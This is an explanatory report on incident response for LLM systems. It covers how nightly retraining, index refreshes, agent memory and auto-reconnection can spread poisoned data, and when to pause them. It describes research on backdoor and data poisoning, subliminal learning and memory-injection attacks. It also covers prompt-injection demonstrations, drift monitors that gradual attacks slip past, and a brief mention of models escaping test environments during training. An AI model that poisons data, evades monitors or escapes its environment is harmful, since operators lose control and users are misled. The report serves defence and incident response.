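# Pausing automated retraining and reconnection after LLM security incidents, and bringing systems back under manual review

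## What retrains and reconnects by itself, and what counts as an incident

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Companies usually connect it to documents, notes from earlier sessions, and software that lets it look up an order or send an email. Much of this stays up to date without supervision, which is good engineering under normal conditions. Each day's conversations become training data overnight, edited documents reach the model within the hour, and dropped connections are restored before anyone notices.

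After a security incident, automatic jobs can work against the people making repairs because they keep running during the investigation. Responders may therefore order a pause, which is a deliberate stop of named automatic jobs and links. Only a named person may lift it. Responders then look for a known-good version, which is a saved state that evidence dates to before the compromise and whose integrity someone has checked. People review that version by hand and bring the system back through a staged return, restoring its users, data and permissions a part at a time and deciding between steps whether to continue.

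### Parts that change without a person's decision

The model itself can change on a schedule. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, and a developer can automate it. A nightly script might collect recent conversations and user ratings, filter out what looks unusable and train on the rest. The result may be a new checkpoint, a saved copy of all the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). More often, for a job this frequent, it is an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a base model to adjust its behaviour. Adapters take little compute to train, which makes a nightly schedule practical. Nobody picks the individual examples, so a record of them matters later. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, treats it as essential to be able to track which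 user inputs entered the training data and what effect they had.

A newly trained model does not affect users until it is put into service, a step engineers call promotion. In an automated pipeline, a script runs the new version through a fixed set of tests, compares its scores with a threshold or with those of the version in use, and switches traffic to it if the scores are good enough. The tests cover only what their writers thought to check, so a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, can leave the scores unchanged. Fully automated retraining requires both training that starts on a schedule or signal and a way for the resulting model to replace the one in use without a person's decision.

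Automatic promotion also makes it harder to tell which model gave a particular answer, since a system that promotes a new adapter every night can go through seven versions in a week. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that incident reports give the exact model and system version, and that developers keep a change log for each new model version so that investigators can check whether a recent update introduced the problem.

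An LLM system's answers can change without any training. Many systems draw on a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents that supplies text for their answers. A refresh job looks for new or edited files, splits them into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and writes the result to the index. When a user asks something, the system converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model along with the question. A new document can therefore change the answer to the next question, often without being tested first, even though the model's weights stay the same.

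Agent memory works similarly, except that the model writes it. During one session, an LLM system saves notes that it reads in later sessions, such as a customer's preference for email over the telephone. A person may never see such a note, and it can persist for months after the conversation ends.

Other automatic steps concern links. A connector is the software and credentials that let an LLM system read from or act in another system, and reconnection means restoring a link between the LLM system and its data, tools, users or other systems, whether by hand or automatically. Much of it happens automatically because links fail all the time for dull reasons:

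- **Token renewal.** A connector typically proves its identity with an access token that expires after a short period, perhaps an hour. Before or after expiry it exchanges a longer-lived credential for a fresh token. The expiry of one token therefore does not end the connector's access.
- **Retries.** When a request fails, the software waits and sends it again, usually with longer gaps each time. Some systems hold failed requests in a queue for hours and send them once the other side answers.
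- **Failover.** When a service stops responding, traffic moves to a standby, which may sit in another data centre and may run a different version of the model.
- **Restoring a declared configuration.** Engineers write a file that specifies what should be running: which model version, how many copies, which connectors. A deployment tool compares the file with the actual state every few minutes and corrects any difference, including one that a person made on purpose.

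These jobs are a normal part of running the system, but they cause difficulty because they touch so much of it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists what an LLM incident may involve: prompts, retrieved documents, memories, model versions, tool calls, credentials, users and third-party services. It adds that the root cause may be a combination of what someone typed, how the model behaved, what the index held and what a tool did. The jobs above can replace retrieved documents, memories, model versions and credentials while an investigator is still looking at them.

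### An invented support assistant

In a hypothetical case, a company runs an assistant that answers its customers' questions. The assistant refreshes its retrieval index every hour, on the hour. Each night at 02:00 it trains an adapter on the previous day's conversations and promotes the adapter automatically. It has two connectors, one to the customer records and one to email.

On Monday at 10:05, a poisoned document enters the file store that feeds the index. Poisoning means planting data that changes what a model learns, retrieves or remembers. The planted text might be a plain falsehood, such as a wrong refund rule, or a prompt injection, which is text that makes an LLM follow an outsider's instructions instead of its operator's. Somebody notices the document on Thursday at 15:05, 77 hours later.

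### When an event becomes an incident

The incident in this example could begin when the document arrives on Monday morning, when it harms a customer, or when somebody finds out on Thursday afternoon. This depends on which definition the company uses, and the two best-known definitions come from fields with different concerns.

The cybersecurity definition of an incident comes from a 2014 US statute on federal information security. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) repeat it in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the standard guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They define an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, but the guidance covers only those that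 concern cybersecurity. An incident actually or imminently endangers, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system that handles it. An actual or imminently threatened violation of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies also counts. They add that it often takes further analysis to tell whether an adverse event points to an incident.

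The other definition starts from harm. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published it in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) after more than 18 months of deliberation among experts and officials. As OECD's *Name it to tame it* sets it out, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

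- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

If the harm is only potential, the OECD's word is "hazard".

These definitions give different dates for the support assistant's incident. If whoever planted the document had no right to do so, NIST's definition is met on Monday, because the integrity of the company's information is already in danger. Under the OECD's definition, the document is a hazard until somebody comes to harm, which might be an hour later or never. The 02:00 training job and the hourly refresh are both authorized to run, so NIST's phrase "without lawful authority" applies to the document rather than to the jobs, which process it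 like any other data.

The definitions also differ on the opposite case, harm without an attack. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit software security project, recounts how Air Canada's chatbot invented a bereavement-fare policy without any outside interference, and a tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The guide speaks well of the OECD's approach but defines an incident even more broadly, as any event where an AI system's behaviour or misbehaviour leads to "unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes". CoSAI sorts incidents by the part affected (data, model, deployment, infrastructure, user interaction) and includes agents that take unexpected actions, such as closing a curtain when the user says "thanks".

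The OECD's threshold comes rather late for deciding on a pause, because the training pipeline would keep running until a customer had demonstrably lost money. OWASP's takes in too much and could halt a company's pipeline over something as minor as a curtain, though pausing too late is the worse mistake. A workable definition keeps NIST's concern with compromise and adds the model's behaviour: an incident is an event that has compromised, or may have compromised, an LLM system's data, behaviour or access, or that has caused effects nobody authorised. The words "may have" matter most in a system that retrains at night, because gathering proof can easily take longer than the hours left before the 02:00 run.

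### The response cycle

Security teams usually describe their work on an incident as a cycle: prepare, detect, contain, eradicate, recover, learn.

To prepare for incidents, the organisation lists its models, datasets and connectors, writes down procedures and settles who has authority over what. Nelson and colleagues note that an incident policy usually states which roles may disconnect or shut down technology. For AI systems, CoSAI adds who may push new model weights to production. In a pipeline with automatic promotion, a script pushes the weights, so preparation has to include naming a person who can overrule it.

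Detection covers both noticing that something is wrong and establishing what it is. OWASP lists a shift in a model's behaviour after retraining on new data as one sign of data poisoning. Retraining is also meant to change behaviour, so this sign is useful only to a team that knows how the model behaved before and which changes to expect.

Containment limits the damage but may not remove its cause. It includes pausing and quarantine, which keeps suspect data or files intact but out of reach of training, retrieval and deployment. Eradication then removes the cause, such as a planted document, a stolen credential or a software flaw. Recovery restores the service from a state that people have reason to trust. *AI Sandbox* (2026), a technical report on one AI platform, gives a compact version of these steps in its incident playbook. Its recovery step is a verified restore from clean backups with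 integrity checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes.

The last step is to review the incident and learn from it. The AI Sandbox playbook allows ten working days for the review and has staff rehearse twice a year for a data breach and misuse of a model. CoSAI suggests holding the review within one to two weeks of resolution.

NIST has moved away from drawing incident response as a cycle. Its 2012 edition had four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. According to Nelson and colleagues, that model suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and were usually over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they want organisations to share lessons as soon as they find them, not at the end. Their revision arranges the work under the six Functions of NIST's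 general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons from all six go into an "Improvement" category within Identify.

Most writing on AI still uses the older phases. OWASP organises its advice by them. CoSAI maps its advice to the new Functions in an opening table, but its detailed workflow follows the four old phases. Readers can easily take the older sequence to mean that an automated system stops changing while people move from one step to the next, and neither arrangement fully removes this weakness.

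### The main guidance, and what it offers on retraining

Three documents form the core of the published guidance, and all of them are voluntary for private companies. One is NIST Special Publication 800-61, revision 3, which NIST wrote under its statutory duty to issue guidelines for US federal agencies. Other organisations may use it voluntarily. It became final on April 3, 2025, and NIST's *Incident Response* page still showed it as the newest revision in spring 2026. It covers computing in general and gives few instructions. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details of incident response change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for a single fixed publication to hold them.

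The OWASP guide (version 1.0, July 28, 2025) is closer to a set of instructions. A panel of experts wrote it for security staff who may know little about generative AI, to complement their existing procedures. CoSAI operates under OASIS, a body that develops open technical standards. Its framework (version 1.0, October 27, 2025) goes into more technical detail than OWASP's guide and includes sample playbooks in a format that software can execute.

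Retraining appears in the AI-specific documents mostly as a remedy. Both OWASP and CoSAI list it among the ways to recover a compromised model, provided that the data or the baseline is trustworthy. OWASP also advises companies to "Gate model updates or re-training events behind risk assessments," which bears directly on automatic jobs. This advice is in the chapter on supply-chain attacks, in a list of good practices for deployment and monitoring, so it covers routine model releases rather than incident response. It doesn't specify who makes the assessment or what would count as failing it. Even so, a company that followed it could hardly run the 02:00 job as the support assistant does. Elsewhere, OWASP advises responders to secure a snapshot if a model is learning continuously, which at least accounts for the possibility that the evidence is changing while they work.

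CoSAI, by contrast, proposes learning from an incident by feeding material from it into later rounds of adversarial training or of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This is sensible if someone selects and labels the material, but the attack becomes training data again if an automatic job picks it up unlabelled.

Stopping a training schedule as an emergency measure gets much less attention. It does not appear in OWASP's containment lists for attacks on AI systems and on supply chains, nor in CoSAI's table of containment strategies, although CoSAI's "component isolation" could be read broadly enough to include it. The clearest mention is in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a research agenda based on an expert workshop and interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil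 society. *AI Security Priorities* ranks incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among the areas the field should work on, and notes that an AI provider may need to freeze its fine-tuning pipelines or roll back to checkpoints known to be safe. Several authors work for companies that could profit from the paper's recommendations, as they disclose, but a freeze is not an obvious source of profit. The paper gives the freeze as an example of a provider's response and does not include a procedure for it.

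## How automatic retraining and reconnection can spread an incident

Stopping scheduled training during an incident guards against two risks. The next run may learn from contaminated data, and a model that uses tools while it trains may take harmful actions during the run. A measure that addresses one risk may not address the other.

The only danger to the support assistant is contaminated data. Its 02:00 job reads stored conversations and adjusts an adapter so that the model predicts the answers in them more closely. The job doesn't send email or open customer records, so it can harm customers only if the adapter it produces is put into service.

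Harmful actions during training are mainly a problem in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. If the task is to repair software or look something up online, an attempt can involve running real commands and sending real requests. A model that escapes its test environment does so during the run, before there is a finished checkpoint to examine, so keeping the checkpoint out of service comes too late. Responders have to stop the run and cut off its network access and credentials. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, described in a later section, were related to this danger. The damage a run can do depends on which systems it can reach and what it can do there. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that an agent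 without write access cannot delete protected data on its own. A company that only fine-tunes an assistant on its own logs can usually ignore the problem, unless the tests before promotion let the new version call real tools.

Contaminated data can spread through an automated pipeline in five ways. Researchers have tested some of them closely, but others are inferred from how the pipeline's jobs work.

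### Poisoned data enters the weights

The worry about systems that learn from whatever the public types is older than LLMs. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. A week later the bot came back online, by accident according to Microsoft, and the company withdrew it again. Tay, often cited as a case of poisoned training, is an imperfect example because some of the worst messages came from users telling it to repeat their words, and outsiders still don't know how much it had learned from its other conversations.

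Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a few bad examples can do much harm among many good ones by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were generally trained on proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (word fragments) for each weight. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each one began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, so that a model would learn to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

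The researchers compared the models' output with and without the trigger using perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted a rise above 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both, so its success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data.

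Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is what a nightly retraining job does. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when a question contained the trigger. With training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the set held somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. A company therefore can't count on the extra clean data from a busy day to stop an attack from working.

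The poisoned models also looked normal in use. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. It scored 75% on a set of school science questions, while a copy fine-tuned without poison scored 50%. The researchers suspect that the poisoned model scored higher because its training set was more varied. An automatic promotion script that compared those two scores would have chosen the poisoned model.

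Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When the researchers put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with clean ones, the backdoor had almost stopped working after 100,000 examples. The backdoor faded much more slowly when they continued pretraining (the long first phase of training on general text) on clean text. Examples that taught the opposite behaviour worked faster. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor to below 30%.

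These results are less alarming than those of *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built backdoors into models and found that they survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Souly and colleagues found that their pretraining backdoors did not survive comparable training. They regard the question as open, however, because they used smaller models and only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the Souly study, adds that its main finding concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

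Scheduled retraining could in principle help repair a model if the training data is clean. At 2,000 conversations a day, a company would need 50 days to collect 100,000 examples, and during an incident nobody can yet confirm that any of them are clean.

### A compromised model's outputs become training data

The 02:00 job trains only on conversations, so the planted document in the support assistant's file store affects training indirectly. On Monday at 11:00, the hourly refresh copies the document into the index. A customer then asks about a refund, the assistant retrieves the false rule and repeats it, and the software saves the conversation. On Tuesday at 02:00, the job trains an adapter on Monday's conversations, including that one. The new adapter may now give the false rule even when the index returns nothing about refunds, and its answers go into Wednesday's training set.

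Deleting the document on Thursday afternoon stops only the first step. Friday's run would still train the model on Thursday's conversations, including about fifteen hours of them from before anyone noticed the problem.

A filter that searched the logs for the false rule would catch the obvious cases. A line of experiments on "subliminal learning" raises the possibility that this is not enough. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the design:

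1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it only to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on what is left, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before, although nobody reading the training data would find a cat in it.

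Nief and colleagues wanted to know when this happens. They worked with LoRA, a common method for making adapters, which leaves the model's original weights W₀ alone and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are two narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and r, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. The researchers generated 10,000 examples for each dataset and varied the rank. When they tested a preference for wolves in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 8.9% of answers mentioned wolves before training. After training, the share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the effect disappeared.

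The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that an operator places before each conversation. The 50.4% figure came from testing the student with the same system prompt used in its training. Testing it without a system prompt gave 12.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile. Cloud and colleagues had found it more consistently in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check whether the same explanation applies.

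*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the trait does not pass from teacher to student when their base models differ. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent within one base model, but that recent work has also found it across models when the teacher is asked about a broad range of subjects.

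The support assistant's nightly adapter fits the favourable conditions fairly well, because it is always trained on the same base model and probably with the same system prompt that the assistant uses in service. Otherwise the case differs greatly from the experiments, where the teacher wrote every example under the influence of the trait, which was usually a fondness for some animal. A wrong refund rule that surfaces in some of a day's conversations should give a weaker signal. The experiments show that the remaining conversations aren't certain to be clean just because none of them mentions refunds, but they don't show that a poisoned assistant would pass on its faults invisibly.

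Ordinary quality checks may not catch subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* notes that subliminal learning need not reduce performance at all. This differs from the better-known problem of model collapse, in which models that train repeatedly on generated text get measurably worse. Defences are at an early stage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes one that needs several datasets for the same task, most of them clean. It stops the model from showing the trait but not from learning it.

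### A clean component picks up the contamination again

Responders usually repair one part of a system at a time, while automatic jobs keep the parts consistent with each other. If a repaired part synchronises with one that is still contaminated, it becomes contaminated again.

Automated jobs can undo a manual fix even when they work as designed. Suppose that on Thursday at 15:30 an engineer removes the planted passages from the support assistant's index but leaves the file in the file store. At 16:00 the refresh adds the file again because it is missing from the index. Or suppose she replaces Thursday's adapter with Monday's by hand. If the configuration file still names Thursday's adapter, the deployment tool restores it within minutes.

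Matsuoka makes the same point about larger systems, using a hypothetical company where many agents share software and memory. Someone has planted a dormant instruction in that memory, and a later email activates it. Deleting the email leaves the instruction in memory, and replacing the model leaves any compromised plug-in in place. An ordinary rollback may restore the dormant instruction along with everything else, and uncleaned agents can reinfect the rebuilt ones.

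Matsuoka also uses epidemic arithmetic to work out when such a spread sustains itself. In a simpler example than his, with made-up numbers, one group of agents reads email and another can change files. Each contaminated agent contaminates an average of 0.6 others in its own group and 0.5 in the other group. If the groups were separate, the spread would die out, because each contaminated agent would produce only 0.6 new ones. When the groups are connected, each produces 1.1 and the total grows. Matsuoka's own example has a growth factor of 1.092, which falls to 0.381 once the company isolates the agents from outside input and limits what they can store. These figures come from assumed inputs, so they illustrate why links between systems matter but don't predict how fast a real outbreak would move.

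The most experimental evidence is for agent memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can poison it just by asking questions. One target was an agent that looks up patients' records. The attacker asks a routine question about patient A and adds a remark that A's data is now saved under patient B. The agent follows the remark, answers with B's data and stores the exchange as an example for later. The attacker repeats the question, shortening the remark each time, until the memory holds a normal-looking question about A with an answer about B. When somebody else asks about A, the agent retrieves that example and copies its reasoning. Across three kinds of agent, the attackers got their records into memory 98.2% of the time and produced the wrong reasoning 76.8% of the time.

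Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, suspected that these rates were partly due to nearly empty memories. They repeated the attack on a medical-records agent, first with an empty memory and then with six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient.

| Model | Memory at the start | Attacker's record retrieved or accepted | Wrong patient's data used |
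|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Empty | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Six legitimate entries | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Empty | 100% | 52.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Six legitimate entries | 99.95% | 0% |

The study covered only one pair of patients, but the drop was large. The result complicates recovery. CoSAI lists resetting the memory among its containment measures for LLMs with memory. A reset removes the poisoned entries, but it also returns the agent to the empty state in which this attack worked best.

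Later work suggests that a full memory generally offers little protection. The attacker in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) can only send messages to the victim, which is less access than Dong and colleagues gave theirs. For instance, an email might claim that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address, and the user's next message to that colleague goes to the attacker. Across five existing agent designs, about 98% of the attacks got into memory and about 60% took effect later.

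*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that poisoned memories corrupted their answers in 55% to 67% of cases. Entries from other agents or from tools did more damage than entries from users, so restoring an agent's connectors reopens the more dangerous channels. Saving fewer memories would reduce the risk, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that storing and retrieving a great deal, which makes agents vulnerable, also makes them good at long tasks.

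### New versions overwrite the evidence

To work out what happened, investigators need the system as it was during the incident. CoSAI advises making forensic copies, including the model's weights and the retrieval index, before containment starts. It also recommends preserving the model's raw outputs, because a model generally does not give exactly the same answer to the same input twice. Investigators may therefore be unable to reproduce an output they have lost.

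Automatic jobs can unintentionally erase evidence of an incident. An index refresh usually overwrites old passages, so if a planted document is later edited or withdrawn by its author, the original can disappear from the index within the hour. Pipelines also commonly delete old versions on a schedule to save on storage costs.

Automatic deletion can also remove the adapter needed for repair. Suppose the support assistant's pipeline keeps the four newest adapters. On Thursday afternoon these are the ones from Monday through Thursday. The planted document could have affected any of them except Monday's, which the 02:00 run produced eight hours before the document arrived. Friday's run would create a fifth adapter and delete Monday's. If the pipeline kept only three, it would have deleted Monday's adapter at 02:00 on Thursday, thirteen hours before anyone knew there was a problem.

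### Monitors relearn what is normal

CoSAI lists drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or outputs, as a useful signal, and treats a large drift as a possible sign of poisoning. Many monitors raise an alert when a measurement moves too far from its recent average. But that average also shifts as the measurement drifts, so these monitors can miss a gradual change in any model.

Suppose the support assistant normally promises a refund in 4% of conversations, and the planted rule increases this to 8%. A monitor sends an alert when the day's rate is more than 1.5 times the average of the previous seven days. On the first day of the attack this limit is 6%, so the monitor sends an alert. But each day of the attack enters the average and raises the limit, to 6.9% on the second day and 7.7% on the third. On the fourth day the limit reaches 8.6% and the alerts stop. The problem may well appear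 fixed, even though the planted rule is still keeping the rate at 8%.

A gradual attack might never set off the alarm. If the figure rose by 10% every day, it would stay under the same monitor's limit indefinitely but almost quadruple in two weeks.

Tests before promotion can have the same weakness. A script that compares each new adapter with the one in use will pass a series of small declines, since each adapter only has to be about as good as the one before it. Comparing everything with a fixed reference from before the incident avoids this, but it causes more false alarms over time because customers' questions change with the seasons and with new products. Engineers chose a moving average for that reason.

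### Counting the suspect versions

By 15:05 on Thursday, the hourly job has refreshed the support assistant's index 77 times since the planted document arrived, with the first refresh at 11:00 on Monday. The nightly job has produced three adapters in that time and will produce a fourth in just under 11 hours unless somebody pauses it.

| Adapter | Trained on | How the document could have reached it |
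|---|---|---|
| Monday, 02:00 | Sunday's conversations | No known way |
| Tuesday, 02:00 | Monday's conversations | Answers that drew on the index from 11:00 |
| Wednesday, 02:00 | Tuesday's conversations | The index all day, and the answers of Tuesday's adapter from 02:00 |
| Thursday, 02:00 | Wednesday's conversations | The index all day, and the answers of Tuesday's and Wednesday's adapters |
| Friday, 02:00, if nobody pauses the job | Thursday's conversations | The index until somebody cleans it, and the answers of Wednesday's and Thursday's adapters |

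The adapters from Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are suspect only because the pipeline made them after the earliest known contamination and no one has cleared them yet. They may be fine. Perhaps nobody asked about refunds on Monday, so Tuesday's adapter was not trained on the false rule. Or perhaps customers did ask, but in too few conversations to change the model's behaviour. In the test by Sunil and colleagues, when Llama's memory already held six legitimate entries, it accepted nearly every poisoned record but never used the wrong patient's data. Similarly, across the 77 refreshes, the job may have copied a single planted document once and then left it alone.

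The label can also miss affected adapters, because Monday's adapter counts as clean only with respect to this document. If the investigation finds another such document from the previous week, the count starts earlier and Monday's adapter becomes suspect too. A fault in the weights carries over directly if the nightly job starts from the previous night's adapter. If the job starts from the base model instead, the fault has to pass through the conversations each time, and a day on which no one raises the subject may end it.

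### Where the argument for a pause is weaker

Some incidents never reach the training data. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, sorts these attacks partly by where they persist. An injected prompt may last only for one session. A poisoned document persists in the index and a planted note in the agent's memory, while over-broad cloud access lasts as long as the token that grants it. A compromised plug-in can return through its update channel. If a thief is using the support assistant's email token, stopping the 02:00 retraining job won't block his access, and the useful step is to stop the connector from renewing the token. Pausing retraining also has drawbacks, which a later section covers. The company should still check whether the attacker's conversation was logged before ruling out training as a concern, because in a pipeline like this one it would be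 training data by the next morning.

The experiments also make assumptions that favor the attacker. Souly and colleagues assume the attacker can write both the question and the answer for a fixed number of training examples, and they say the feasibility of this has been studied less well for fine-tuning than for text from the public web. Dong and colleagues assume that all users share one memory. If each customer had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account.

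Successful experiments on separate steps also do not prove that anyone has carried out the whole sequence. Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found parts of his scenario in real incidents, but no public record of a dormant instruction that spread through a population of agents, activated and caused coordinated destruction. He considers each component technically credible but warns against presenting a plausible combination of them as something that has happened.

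A company's risk depends largely on how much of a training example an outsider can write. A customer of the support assistant writes only the questions, which gives an attacker less control than Souly and colleagues assumed. But whoever planted the refund document also influences the answers to every customer who asks about refunds, and the 02:00 job trains on both the questions and the answers.

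## Deciding whether a bug is a security matter

When the support assistant's staff find the false refund rule on Thursday at 15:05, they can't tell from the text alone whether an attacker planted it or a colleague uploaded an old draft. The next training run starts in just under 11 hours, so they have to decide whether to treat the rule as a security matter before they know its cause. Often they would have even less evidence, perhaps one customer's complaint that the assistant gave a wrong answer.

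### Why faults and attacks look alike

Security teams usually distinguish a program that fails by accident from one that somebody has made fail. This is easier in conventional software, which can keep instructions apart from data. A website can send a customer's name to its database separately from the command that stores it, so the database never runs the name as a command. An LLM receives the operator's instructions, the customer's question and any retrieved documents as one stretch of text, and it can treat any part of it as an instruction. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of an attack on Microsoft's office assistant, Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out that checking the format of the input works against injected database commands but not reliably against prompt injection, because ordinary language has no fixed format to check.

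LLM outputs also vary between runs, because the system usually picks each word at random from the likelier candidates. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, written in late 2024, explains that when staff who check bug reports can't reproduce a fault, they don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the fault appears once in a hundred tries. A fault that appears in 1% of runs has only a 63% chance of showing up at least once in 100 attempts, and a team needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance.

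A wrong answer can also do damage directly if other software acts on it. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) discusses an LLM that changed a "break" to a "continue" while moving code from one file to another. The change turned a statement that logged errors into an infinite loop, which crashed the system. Nobody had attacked the system, but the crash had the same effect as an attack meant to take it down.

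### Five questions about what the fault can do

Intent is hard to establish quickly, so a triage test works better without it. These five questions concern what a fault can do, whoever caused it:

1. **Can an outsider influence the input?** This covers every text that reaches the model, including web pages, emails and the results of tools. OWASP describes a demonstration against ChatGPT Operator, an agent that browses the web for its user. Researchers hid instructions in a web page, and when the agent opened the page it collected private data from a site where the user was logged in and sent the data elsewhere. They never had to type anything into the agent itself.
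2. **Does the fault cross a permission boundary?** If the support assistant tells a customer the wrong total for her own order, it has made a mistake. If it tells her the total of somebody else's order, it has crossed a boundary, even if the figure is correct.
3. **Can it expose data?** Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about LLM security, names three conditions that together make theft by prompt injection possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. The way out can be as small as an image in an answer, because the image's web address can carry a customer's name to whoever runs the server. Data can also leak without an attacker, so removing one of the three conditions doesn't settle the matter.
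4. **Can it trigger an action?** MathGPT, a prototype in OWASP's guide, used GPT-3 to write short programs for maths problems and then ran them. A malicious prompt got it to write a program that printed the system's secret settings, including an access key. If MathGPT had only displayed the program, the key would have stayed secret.
5. **Does its effect persist in weights, index or memory?** A garbled answer is gone when the conversation ends, provided that nothing stores it. The refund document stays in the index, and its effect may already have reached an adapter.

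### What the answers call for

A fault may need a pause, a security ticket, or both. A pause makes sense when the fault could do more damage while people investigate. A security ticket makes sense when somebody could exploit the fault or when it has already broken a rule about access, because the ticket brings in staff who know how to look for an attacker and preserve evidence.

| What the team finds | Response |
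|---|---|
| The effect persists, and the team can't find and quarantine every affected item before the next automatic run | Pause the job that would copy it |
| The fault can still expose data or cause unauthorised actions | Pause the link that it uses |
| The fault crosses a permission boundary or exposes data | Security ticket |
| An outsider can use the fault to trigger an action or to leave something that persists | Security ticket |
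| None of these | Ordinary repair |

Outsider influence isn't enough by itself, because anybody can type into a customer-facing assistant. The top row has a deadline for a similar reason. The support assistant's training logs keep every wrong answer, so without the deadline every mistake would stop the training. If the assistant tells one customer the wrong opening hours, someone can remove that conversation before 02:00 and correct the source. But the refund document has been in the index for three days and nobody knows which conversations drew on it, so it calls for a pause. It also calls for a security ticket unless the company can rule out that an outsider put the document in the file store.

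If it is unknown whether a bug exposed data or whether its effects persist, the answer to that question should be treated as yes, at least until the next automatic run. This follows from defining an incident to include events that *may* have compromised a system. The assumption needs an expiry time, though, because otherwise old unanswered questions accumulate and keep parts of the system switched off for no current reason.

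Under OWASP's procedure, responders consider more before declaring an incident: how critical the system is, what has stopped working, whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction, whether data is compromised, what other operations depend on the output, what harm could follow, and which outside parties are involved. They then score the declared incident from 1 to 4 on several kinds of impact, and the highest score becomes the severity. Using the highest score is sensible, since an average would let four mild scores hide a serious leak. But responders often can't tell an attack from a malfunction on the first afternoon, and OWASP's sample target for a critical incident is to begin containment in under 15 minutes. The five questions are meant for those minutes, and OWASP's fuller assessment can follow.

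### Five public cases

The table applies the test to five known failures. Some entries are judgement calls.

| Case | Outsider can influence input | Crosses a boundary | Exposes data | Triggers an action | Persists | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
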